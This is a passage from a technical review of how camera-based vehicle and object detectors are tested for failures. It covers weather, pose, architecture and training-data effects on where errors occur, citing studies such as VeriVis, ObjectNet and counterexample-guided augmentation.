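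In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of selection rules for road images. They added fog, darkness, rain and snow to 7,481 real road photographs and ran three vehicle detectors on them. A detector passes a weather setting if its F1 score, which penalises both missed vehicles and false boxes, is at least 0.65. Three weather factors at nine levels each give 729 settings, and testing one setting means running the detector on the whole collection.

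The method calculates, for each untested setting, the probability p that the detector passes. The product p(1 − p) is largest when passing and failing are equally likely. The search picks the test that should reduce the sum of these products the most, so a test can be useful because of the information it gives about other settings. The search stops once the share of uncertain settings has stayed at or below 10% for three updates in a row.

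Li and colleagues compared ten selection rules in 190 runs each, with a limit of 128 tests per run. A run succeeded if its map misclassified at most 5% of the true failures and at most 5% of the true passes, and left few settings uncertain. Random selection succeeded in 58 runs. Pure exploration, which tests wherever the model is most uncertain, succeeded in 120. Following the border from one grid cell to the next succeeded once. Their own rule succeeded in all 190 runs, but so did two older rules that also weigh closeness to the border against uncertainty. Most of the gain therefore comes from balancing these two factors, and the choice of formula matters less.

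With its own stopping rule, the new method used 69 tests on average, and 188 of the 190 maps met the limits on wrong decisions when testing stopped. The other two runs had small error regions, which were again the hardest case. The detector failed at only six or thirteen of the 729 settings, and the map missed one of those failures.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict when a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one will agree on whether a test ends in failure, and uses the slow one only when agreement is doubtful. This method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the slow simulator as using that simulator alone. The tests covered complete driving systems, and the fast simulators supplied exact object positions instead of sensor data. Such simulators can't reveal an image classifier's errors, so testing a classifier this way would require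 a fast image renderer.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generative model that learns what failures look like and produces more of them. It scored 0.43 for coverage of the known failures, compared with 0.24 for the cross-entropy method, an older search that repeatedly narrows its sampling around the worst cases found so far. The model helps once a tester has failures for it to learn from, but is less suited to finding the first one.

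### The cow in the Udacity simulator

In their cow experiment, Dreossi and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, through to collisions. A simulated car follows fixed waypoints while its camera sends images to a CNN, which classifies them as "cow" or "not cow". Whenever the CNN outputs "cow", the emergency braking system stops the car.

The network has eight layers: three rounds of convolution and pooling, a fully connected layer and an output layer. The data set had 1,000 road images from the simulator, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The network reached an accuracy of 0.95 on the validation images, or about ten errors. With so few validation images, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 9%.

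The search then covered the three parameters (sideways position, rotation and red channel), once with Halton points and once with a grid. Both sets of samples revealed a cluster of errors in the same corner of the parameter space. One set also contained a single error surrounded by correct answers. The validation accuracy shows neither the cluster nor the single error.

The car was required to keep its distance from the cow above zero at all times. Dreossi and colleagues ran simulations with the misclassified images, and the car hit the cow in most of them. They don't report counts, so the exact collision rate is unknown. Because the simulations began from known errors, they show that these errors can cause collisions in a car that relies on the classifier alone, but not how often the car would hit a cow in ordinary driving.

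### Clusters and isolated errors

A cluster of errors probably has a common cause, and the tester can describe the cluster as a range of parameters, for example "cows on the far left, seen from behind, in weak red light". Developers can then add training images from that range, prevent the system from relying on the classifier there, or have another sensor take over. Testing more samples along the edge of the cluster shows what range these measures need to cover. Clusters are also more urgent than isolated errors because their errors can persist over many frames.

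An isolated error needs a closer look before anyone changes the network. The picture may be faulty. If it isn't, the error may be the only sample that fell inside a larger region of errors. With 1,000 samples in three dimensions, neighbouring samples are roughly a tenth of each range apart. The cow's sideways position spans 8 metres, so the spacing in that dimension is about 80 centimetres, which leaves room for an error region that matters on the road.

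The tester can check whether an error is isolated or part of a cluster by sampling around it. A box that extends a tenth of the range in every direction from the error fills 0.8% of the cube. If the classifier gets 30 of 100 random samples in that box wrong, the error belongs to a region that fills about 0.24% of the cube, and the tester should treat it as a cluster. If it gets all 100 right, the errors in the box fill less than 0.024% of the cube, with 95% confidence. Retraining on that one picture would then achieve little, since similar isolated errors probably exist elsewhere. Software that compares successive frames is a better defence against them, as long as the errors disappear when the car moves.

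### Why a search without errors is not a proof

The procedure shows only how the network classifies the pictures it tests. For any finite set of settings, some classifier is right at all of them and wrong at every other setting. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that complete coverage may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Low discrepancy limits the size of the empty boxes but does not restrict the network's answers inside them.

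A Gaussian process predicts the score in the gaps, but its predictions depend on the smoothness assumption built into the kernel. In the importance-sampling paper's drone example, the failure region estimated with a Gaussian process left out some actual failures.

Samples can be part of a proof if there is also a proven limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the answer is "car" whenever the score is at least 0.5, every sample scores at least 0.8, and no setting is more than 0.1 away from a sample. If the score can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, it can fall by at most 0.3 between any setting and its nearest sample, so the answer is "car" everywhere. If the limit is 30 instead of 3, the samples have to be ten times closer together, which takes about 1,000 times as many pictures in three dimensions. The limit has to cover the image generator as well as the network. If the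 generator moves the car in whole-pixel steps, the picture changes abruptly and such a limit may not exist.

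## How network architecture changes where errors appear

A network's architecture is the type, size and order of its layers. Two networks trained on the same photographs can have different error regions. Architecture is hard to establish as the cause because most published comparisons also vary something else.

### AlexNet and Inception-v3 on a desert road

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Inception-v3 is much deeper, and many of its layers apply kernels of several sizes side by side. Dreossi and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained versions of both on pictures of one car on one desert road. They used lattice sampling to choose 1,000 combinations of lateral position, distance and brightness.

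Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet, though the study gives no figure for the difference. AlexNet was usually right when the car was in one of the two lanes, but tended to miss it in the middle of the road. For a dark picture (brightness 0.2) with the car 40 metres away, AlexNet's interpolated map shows errors at lateral positions from 0.4 to 0.5.

Dreossi and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's training included too few cars in the middle of the road. That may be true, but the training images probably included enough cars in the middle of the picture, because photographers usually put their subject near the centre. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this bias as ubiquitous in image datasets.

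Inception-v3 had an isolated error at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), where the car is on the left, 4.88 metres away, in a picture of medium brightness. These coordinates match the 58th point of a 300-point lattice built from √2 and √3, since 58/300 = 0.1933 and the fractional parts of 58√2 and 58√3 are 0.0244 and 0.4589. The error probably came from the 300-point lattice rather than a 1,000-point one, in which every lateral position would be a multiple of 0.001. Neighbours in the 300-point lattice are roughly 15% of each range apart, or 30 metres on the distance scale. Correct answers at that spacing leave room for an error region several metres long.

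The study's "error rates" of 0.0867 for AlexNet and 0.1733 for Inception-v3 measure how often each network disagreed with its interpolated map on 300 test cases, not how often it missed cars. AlexNet made more mistakes than Inception-v3 despite its lower rate. Inception-v3's map may be less accurate because its errors are more scattered, and linear interpolation reproduces one solid error region better than many small ones.

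### SqueezeDet and YOLO

Dreossi and colleagues also compared two detectors on 1,000 Halton-sampled pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, generally gave high confidence scores and accurate boxes but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. With YOLO, a general-purpose detector, confidence and IoU fell as the car moved away, and the blind spot was on the far left.

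An average score would hide this difference. If the two detectors ran together, each could detect the car in some of these pictures where the other misses it. But the result holds for one car and one background, and the detectors' training data probably differed as much as their layers.

Flipping every picture from left to right would help to find the cause of YOLO's blind spot. If the blind spot stays on the left of the frame, the network treats that part differently. If it moves to the right, something in the background is responsible, such as a dark verge behind the car. The Berkeley pictures can't distinguish these explanations, because moving a car across a fixed background also changes what surrounds it.

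### VeriVis and six ImageNet classifiers

Sampling leaves gaps between the tested settings. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a tool that avoids these gaps for certain changes to a photograph by testing every distinct result. It can do this because pixel positions and colour values are whole numbers. Adding 10.2 to every colour value gives the same picture as adding 10 once the values are rounded, so testing 10 covers both.

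As a picture is rotated, each pixel moves along a circle, and the picture changes only when some pixel crosses the halfway line to a neighbouring position. VeriVis calculates all the angles at which this happens, sorts them and tests one picture for each. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, a 224 × 224 picture needs at most 95,496 tests. If all of them pass, this proves that the classifier passes at every angle in that range for that photograph. The proof assumes that the software moves each pixel to the nearest position, because software that blends neighbouring pixels can produce pictures that VeriVis did not test.

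A violation occurs when the network's top label for the changed picture differs from its top label for the original. This definition, like that of local robustness, does not depend on the true label.

Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average number of violations per photograph, over ten photographs for each change.

| Network | Brightness | Contrast | Occlusion | Rotation | Shear | Scaling | Shift |
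|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 39.4 | 5,359 | 4,635 | 8,783 | 711 | 20,863 | 56.2 |
| VGG-19 | 42.3 | 3,496 | 1,657 | 25,308 | 61,593 | 2,456 | 49.7 |
| MobileNet | 23.2 | 5,208 | 3,961 | 11,459 | 10 | 1,240 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 8,596 | 1,699 | 9,758 | 6,224 | 47,312 | 19.0 |
| *Maximum tests, 224-pixel input* | 200 | 32,512 | 33,856 | 95,496 | 250,000 | 244,036 | 400 |
| Xception | 21.6 | 3,219 | 5,254 | 10,604 | 63,614 | 13,684 | 197.0 |
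| Inception-v3 | 39.0 | 6,725 | 1,805 | 45,643 | 724 | 369 | 40.0 |
| *Maximum tests, 299-pixel input* | 200 | 32,512 | 67,081 | 225,552 | 810,000 | 788,544 | 400 |

The other five changes (two kinds of smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection) have at most nine settings each and caused between one and six violations on average.

The raw counts aren't comparable across input sizes. Inception-v3 has the most rotation violations, but it was also tested at more than twice as many angles as VGG-19. Its violations amount to 20% of the maximum number of tests, compared with 27% for VGG-19.

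No network has the fewest violations under every type of change. Xception has the fewest under brightness changes and the most under shifts, and the reverse is true of ResNet-50. Ten photographs are also too few to rank the networks. VGG-19 is VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers, yet it has 87 times as many shear violations. VGG-19's average number of shear violations is a quarter of the possible maximum, which two or three fragile photographs could produce on their own.

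Only some violations form regions. For one photograph, MobileNet's errors formed a region that covered every smoothing strength above a threshold. Under changes of brightness, Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as gradient-based testing, which follows the slope of the network's output towards an error.

MobileNet passed every reflection test on 32.8% of 100,000 test photographs, although its ordinary accuracy is 70.7%. The pass rates for median smoothing, erosion and dilation were between 28.5% and 34.6%.

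Pei and colleagues then retrained VGG-16, without changing its architecture, on altered images that had caused violations. The average number of violations fell by up to 60.2%, and by about as much when the retraining and test images came from different photographs. Among the six networks, the highest number of brightness violations is only twice the lowest, so a change in training can matter as much as a change in architecture.

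### Two steering networks

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) compares ResNet18 and NvidiaNet. Both networks output a steering value for a simulated car and do not detect objects. A learned generator turns eight numbers into a small greyscale image of a road, and a verifier checks the steering value for a whole range of those numbers at once.

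Both networks met all five requirements on unaltered pictures. Parameshwaran and Wang then used two levels of brightness change (up to 20% and 40%) and two levels of motion blur, which makes 20 checks per network. ResNet18 passed all 20. NvidiaNet failed three, and all three concerned the same requirement, that the steering value stay between 0.1 and 0.4 in pictures that call for such a turn. (The results list a pass for NvidiaNet at the weaker blur level, although the text describes a failure there.)

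ResNet18 failed the same requirement once the brightness varied by 50%, a level for which the study gives no NvidiaNet results. This suggests that ResNet18 tolerates larger changes before it fails. It does not suggest that the two networks fail in different places, or show which would be the better car detector.

### Downsampling and lost shift invariance

An ideal classifier would give the same answer when a car moves a few pixels sideways. Convolution on its own preserves such shifts because it applies the same kernel everywhere, but pooling does not. Max pooling over pairs of pixels, for example, keeps the larger number in each pair, so it reduces a row with a bright stripe, 0 0 9 9 0 0, to 0 9 0. If the stripe moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 9 9 0 and the output is 0 9 9. The stripe in the output is now twice as wide, so later layers receive a different pattern from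 the same object.

Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier research in which small shifts of this kind caused large changes in a classifier's predictions. One remedy is to blur the numbers slightly before discarding any. In the VeriVis results, shifts of up to 10 pixels changed the top label in 5% of tests for ResNet-50 and 49% for Xception. These shifts also cut off a strip at the edge of the image, so pooling may not be the only cause of the label changes.

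Lost shift invariance could contribute to wide regions of error, such as AlexNet's in the middle of the road, as well as to isolated errors, because a region that is wide on the road can be narrow in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 40 metres away that moves 5 metres sideways shifts by 125 pixels in a 1,000-pixel frame, and by 28 pixels after the frame is shrunk to AlexNet's 227. AlexNet's layers together reduce the picture by a factor of 32, so the whole move is smaller than one step of its final grid.

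### Receptive field and fully connected layers

The receptive field of a number inside a network is the part of the input image that can affect it. In the Berkeley cow classifier, each 3 × 3 convolution widens the field by two steps and each pooling layer widens it by one. A step starts at one pixel and doubles in length after every pooling layer, so the field's width grows layer by layer from 3 pixels to 4, 8, 10, 18 and 22. A cow that is 60 pixels wide doesn't fit into a 22-pixel field, so the fully connected layer has to combine information about the cow's parts.

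A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, so it can learn to recognise wheels in the lower left of the picture without learning to recognise them in the centre. AlexNet ends in such layers, whereas Inception-v3 averages its last array over all positions before computing the scores. This difference may explain AlexNet's dependence on lateral position, but Dreossi and colleagues did not test that explanation. A direct test would be to replace AlexNet's fully connected layers with an average, retrain it on the same photographs and see whether the error region disappears.

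### Padding, grids and anchors

A kernel at the border of an image extends past the last pixel. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, a practice called padding, which gives the network information about the border's location.

*Mind the Pad* (2020) traces a blind spot in the SSD detector to padding. SSD starts from preset boxes, called anchors, at every position of its internal grid. Padding distorted the values in one band of the grid, and the anchors there produced artificially low scores for traffic lights. A clearly visible light in that band scored only 7%, too low to count as a detection. The study also mapped the scores after replacing the zero padding with a mirror image of the border. Changing a single design choice gives much stronger evidence about the effect of architecture than comparing two unrelated detectors.

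According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), at least 1.5% to 3% of the convolutional filters in deep CNNs specialise in locating the padding. These filters occur in popular pretrained networks, so a detector that uses one of these networks as its backbone would probably inherit them.

YOLO's grid may explain why its performance declines with distance. The original version resizes every picture to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into 7 × 7 cells, each 64 pixels wide. The Berkeley pictures for this test were 1242 × 375 pixels, so a distant car of 36 × 30 pixels shrinks to a width of 13 pixels, a fifth of a cell. The original YOLO also ends in fully connected layers, so the cells on the far left have their own weights, which may have been trained on few cars. SqueezeDet has only convolutional layers and uses the same weights everywhere, so its blind spot on the right must have another cause,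 such as padding, downsampling or the background.

Training data can also make errors more common in one part of the picture. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) reports that a detector trained without any objects centred in the left part of the picture performed worse there, although its layers were unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues tested ten detectors and five datasets, scoring each zone of the image separately. One detector scored 15.4 points lower in the outer zone than in the inner one. Detectors that make predictions at every grid position did better near the border, while those that start from a small set of candidates did better in the centre, which is some evidence that architecture affects where errors appear.

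But the gap between zones remained when they compared objects of similar size, and moving objects towards the centre did not reliably improve detection. They attribute most of the gap to subtle differences between objects in the centre and those near the border. This doesn't contradict *Mind the Pad*, because an average over a whole zone can hide a narrow band where the detector misses objects.

### Attention and transformer detectors

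In an attention layer, the network computes how strongly each patch of the picture relates to other patches and uses these weights to combine their information. It can then use a clear patch showing a vehicle's roof to help interpret a blurred patch showing its wheel. A convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant parts of the picture. If attention helps, transformers should lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when a picture is degraded.

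*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern within GLEE, a family of detectors that share a training procedure. On coarsely pixelated images, the version with a convolutional ResNet backbone kept 50% of its accuracy, and the two versions with transformer backbones kept 70% and 84%. Other detectors with similar backbones also usually degraded by similar amounts, regardless of the rest of their design.

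The transformer backbones in GLEE are also several times larger than the ResNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Pathak and colleagues therefore added a small attention module and some trainable inputs to a frozen detector and trained only these additions on road images. On foggy street scenes, the detector's score rose from 21.4 to 28.2, compared with 26.9 after retraining the entire detector. On a second bad-weather dataset, the detector scored 36.1 with the additions and 36.0 with full retraining. The module is a lightweight alternative to full retraining, but these results don't show that attention prevents errors that a convolutional network would make.

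In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 driving images taken on clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors are versions of YOLO, and the other two are Faster R-CNN, a descendant of R-CNN, and DETR, a transformer. They scored the detectors by mean average precision with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

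| Detector | Clear day | Average in bad conditions | Share kept | Loss for cars at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 73% | 27.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 75% | 22.4% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 75% | 21.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 80% | 25.2% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 69% | 34.4% |

Mahin and colleagues rate Faster R-CNN as the most robust because it kept the largest share of its clear-day score in bad conditions. YOLO11m still scored higher in those conditions, which matters more to a driver. The overall scores also weight every class equally, even though the night pictures contain 2,000 cars, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Faster R-CNN's score for cars fell more at night than those of two YOLO versions.

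The detectors also made different kinds of error. At night, Faster R-CNN found 69% of the cars, but only 18% of its car boxes were correct. YOLO11m found 60% of the cars, and 69% of its car boxes were correct. Part of this difference may come from the confidence score at which each detector reports a box.

DETR's result is weak evidence about transformers in general, because its score of 0.28 on clear days suggests that its training went badly. All five detectors used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate in DETR's original recipe, and using the same rate for every detector can favour the architectures it suits. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the best transformers beat six convolutional detectors on all three datasets and performed more consistently across them. The datasets contained aerial and satellite images, so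 this result may not apply to road scenes.

### A comparison that could isolate architecture

The evidence supports the claim that different trained networks can fail in different places, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from architecture. In the AlexNet and Inception-v3 comparison, the networks also ran in different software, Caffe and TensorFlow, which may prepare pictures differently. Their input sizes differ too, so a car 36 pixels wide in the 1000-pixel frame is 8 pixels wide at AlexNet's input and 11 at Inception-v3's usual 299-pixel input. Giving both networks equally detailed pictures might remove part of Inception-v3's advantage.

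A controlled comparison would use the same software framework, training images, input size and list of accepted labels for every architecture. Each architecture would get the same budget for tuning its training settings, instead of the same settings. The tester would train each one at least five times from different random starting weights, because two copies of the same architecture can also make different errors.

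Disagreement between these repeated runs is the baseline for comparing architectures. If two copies of AlexNet disagree on 8% of the test pictures, and an AlexNet and an Inception-v3 disagree on 9%, architecture explains very little of where the errors are. If the second figure is 25%, architecture explains a good deal. Low disagreement between architectures doesn't mean that the networks are reliable, since they can share errors that come from their common training data.

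The test pictures should combine many cars and backgrounds and be the same for every network. With 10 cars, 20 backgrounds and 1,000 settings, each network labels 200,000 pictures. This takes about 20 minutes at the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19 on a laptop, so training takes most of the time. Adding a mirrored copy of each picture doubles the testing time but shows which blind spots come from the background.

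To find which component causes an error, the tester would change one component at a time and retrain, for example by blurring before pooling, mirroring the border instead of padding it with zeros, or replacing fully connected layers with averaging. If an error region hardly moves between copies trained without the change but shrinks in all five copies trained with it, that component is a likely cause.

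## How training on ImageNet and other data changes the errors

A network's weights depend on its training images, so gaps in those images can produce error regions. To measure this effect, a tester has to keep the architecture fixed and change the training set. Dreossi and colleagues instead varied the architecture, comparing AlexNet with Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet.

### Cars in the centre of the road

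Their suggestion that AlexNet's training included too few cars in the centre of the road is therefore a conjecture. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars after training on the same collection, so a shortage of such images can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute if AlexNet, with its separate weights for every position, needs more examples than Inception-v3.

The backgrounds of the training pictures may also cause errors. Many ImageNet pictures of cars probably show no lane markings, and few are likely to show a car straddling the centre line. Training on driving pictures doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. When Dreossi and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a detector made for driving, it had a blind spot in the middle of the road on the right.

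One could test the conjecture directly by training three copies of AlexNet further, for the same number of steps. One copy would get 1,000 extra pictures of cars in the centre of the road, another would get 1,000 extra pictures of cars in the lanes, and the third would get only its old ImageNet pictures. If the error region shrinks only in the first copy, the conjecture is probably right that AlexNet lacked pictures of cars in the centre. If it shrinks equally in the first two, AlexNet lacked road pictures in general. The extra pictures would need different car models and backgrounds from the test pictures, or the network could memorise them.

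### ImageNet's pictures and labels

Large image collections draw on sites such as Flickr, where people post photographs they want to share, whereas a camera on a vehicle records whatever is in front of it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that this selection excludes many backgrounds, rotations, lighting conditions and partly hidden objects.

ImageNet pictures also usually have one main subject. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, count one object per ImageNet picture and about seven per picture in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object. An ImageNet classifier's scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one label leaves less for the others. For a street scene with a car and a traffic light, "traffic light" is a correct label, but an emergency braking system that receives this label will not brake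 for the car.

The competition also splits the score for "car" among ImageNet's separate labels for types of car. Suppose a network gives 0.22 to "beach wagon" (an estate car), 0.20 to "minivan", 0.13 to "sports car" and 0.30 to "traffic light". A tester who looks only at the top label, "traffic light", records a missed car, while one who first adds up the car labels gets 0.55 and records a correct answer. The choice of rule can therefore change the shape of an error region. At long distances, where the details that distinguish a minivan from a beach wagon disappear, the score may split more evenly and the top-label rule may produce errors that the sum does not.

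Adding up the scores of all car labels can cause false alarms on empty roads. If twelve car labels receive 0.03 each, "car" gets 0.36 and may outscore every other label, although each car label's own score is low. The tester has to choose the rule before testing and use it to measure both false alarms and missed cars.

Pedestrians are a harder case, because ImageNet's 1,000 labels include no general "person" or "pedestrian". *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) matched ImageNet labels with COCO's and paired "jean", the trousers, with "person". A test based on that label would measure how well the network recognises jeans. Developers who need a pedestrian classifier have to replace the final layer and train the new one on pictures of people.

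### Vehicles in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on familiar poses. They bought about 100 three-dimensional object models and kept the 30 most realistic, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest were mostly things found in a street. They rendered each object against a plain background under bright, medium and dark lighting, choosing its pose (three position values and three rotation values) at random. They then used Inception-v3 to classify the images.

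Inception-v3's median accuracy over 30 objects drawn in random poses was 3.09%. A test with the objects upright, turned in steps of 30 degrees and placed at three distances showed that the drawings themselves were not the problem. Inception-v3 classified 83.2% of these drawings correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

That figure does not estimate the error rate in traffic, because the program drew all three rotation angles evenly from the full circle. Fewer than 1% of its poses were within 10 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll. Correct answers were also concentrated close to the camera, which suggests that small size in the image caused some of the errors. The result applies most directly to overturned vehicles and to vehicles that are very close and partly outside the frame.

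They also started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one number at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw (turning left or right). A change of 5.4% in the area of the object's box could also cause an error. But the starting poses were random, and a small change can easily cause an error when the network only just recognises the object, such as a tilted bus. The 83.2% accuracy on upright objects suggests that turning a car on a flat road causes far fewer errors.

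The errors also appeared in other networks. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of shared errors, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of randomly chosen poses. Matching wrong labels are better evidence. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, far more than independent guesses among 1,000 labels would produce.

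YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, was tested on 13 objects that it recognised well in ordinary views. It failed in 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but in only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. For the six vehicles among the 13 objects, it failed in an average of 91% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Since YOLOv3 was trained on different photographs, the problem is not specific to ImageNet. The two datasets may lack the same poses, because people chose what to photograph for both. The networks may also be fragile even near poses they have learned, and the transfer results fit either explanation.

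Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus misclassified poses of 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned the particular 3D models, so adding pictures of one overturned bus to the training data is unlikely to teach a network to recognise a different bus in the same position.

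### ObjectNet

Computer-drawn objects always leave some doubt about realism. Barbu and colleagues avoided it by paying 5,982 people to photograph objects at home. An app chose at random which room to use, how to turn the object and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees, so a chair was as likely to lie on its back in a bathroom as to stand in a living room. After checks, 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object remained, and 113 of these kinds also have ImageNet labels.

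Six ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, ranging from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on those 113 kinds of object than on ImageNet's own pictures. Newer architectures did better on both collections, but the gap hardly narrowed, which suggests that the training data is a common cause. In a preliminary test, people recognised about 95% of the objects.

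The separate contributions of background and viewpoint to the drop are less certain. Barbu and colleagues report that the best and worst conditions differ by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a gap even where a condition has no effect. With about 40 photographs per object and room and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would separate the best of four rooms from the worst by roughly 13 to 15 points. A fairer analysis would rank the rooms on half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half.

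Retraining on a few examples from the new conditions helped only partly. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photographs, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per kind of object and to 50% with 64. Retraining more layers might have raised it further. ObjectNet supports the general claim that accuracy on web photographs overstates accuracy elsewhere, but it contains no cars or outdoor scenes, so it provides no estimate for roads.

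### Pretraining detectors on ImageNet

Most detectors use ImageNet only to pretrain the backbone, before fine-tuning on images labeled with bounding boxes. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists mismatches between the two stages in training objectives, object sizes and categories.

Kaiming He and colleagues tested whether pretraining is necessary. They trained the same detector on COCO twice, once from an ImageNet backbone and once from random weights. They scored both versions by average precision (AP), averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained version scored 40.3 and the other 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the lead had disappeared. Pretraining had supplied basic features such as edges and textures, which the other version needed more time to learn.

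The scores depended on the number of images with bounding boxes. The table gives them for each amount of COCO data, with training settings chosen to suit the pretrained detector.

| COCO training pictures | AP with ImageNet pretraining | AP from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Searching for settings that suited random weights raised the score for 1,000 pictures from 3.5 to 5.4, still well below the pretrained detector's 9.9. Pretraining therefore stopped helping somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 training pictures. That point depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training pictures but an average of only 2.3 objects in each, the pretrained detector still scored higher, at 82.7 against 77.6. When trained on all of COCO and scored at a stricter IoU threshold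 of 0.75, detectors that started from random weights scored about one point higher than pretrained ones, perhaps because ImageNet's labels don't include an object's location.

He and colleagues cite earlier research in which enlarging the pretraining set to 3,000 times the size of ImageNet added only about 1.5 points of AP on COCO. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) describes another earlier experiment, in which ImageNet pretraining improved a COCO detector trained on a fifth of the labels but worsened one trained on all of them.

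*LargeAD* (2025) found a similar pattern when it pretrained networks for laser scanners on large driving datasets. The benefits were clearest when only 1% to 10% of the labels were available for fine-tuning. The pretrained networks also did well on deliberately corrupted scans. Because these networks process laser measurements, the results may not carry over to camera images.

Pretraining may help more when test conditions differ from training conditions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared ImageNet-pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch under such differences. With one training method, pretraining raised average accuracy on real-world data from 48.9% to 65.9%. The study did not test driving. A pretrained detector can still gain from retraining on road images, as one did in Pathak and colleagues' fog test.

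These figures are all averages, so they don't show where the errors occur. Two detectors that each miss 500 of 10,000 cars may miss the same 500 or entirely different ones. The COCO scores of 41.1 and 41.3 are consistent with either. A tester would have to run both detectors on the same settings of distance, position and brightness and compare their error maps to find out whether pretraining moves a blind spot. As with architectures, training several copies of each detector would show how much the maps differ by chance.

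### Adding counterexamples to the training set

Once a search has found errors, the obvious fix is to add the misclassified pictures to the training set with their correct labels. Dreossi and colleagues tested this in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, using SqueezeDet and their 14-parameter generator. After training on 1,500 random pictures, the detector had 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others.

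They then used each of four sampling methods to collect 1,500 counterexamples, which are pictures that the detector got wrong. For each method, they added half of the counterexamples to the training set and kept the other half for testing. The table gives results averaged over five experiments, on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods.

| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
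| Original | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation (crops, flips and blur) | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With random counterexamples | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With Halton counterexamples | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| With counterexamples forced to differ | 76.7% | 88.2% |

Comparing the repaired detectors with the original makes every repair look better than it is, because the test set consists of pictures on which the original failed. A second copy of the original, trained from different starting weights, would probably score higher on those pictures without being any better overall. Standard augmentation is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, training on the Halton counterexamples raised precision by about 10 points and recall by about 7. Some of that gain could come from having new cars and backgrounds in the training set. A further control could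 test this by adding 750 new random pictures, whether or not the detector had failed on them.

Training on the cross-entropy counterexamples, which cluster around the worst cases, improved precision much more than recall, while training on more varied counterexamples improved both. This is consistent with Alcorn and colleagues' finding that their network learned little beyond the particular objects in its retraining set.

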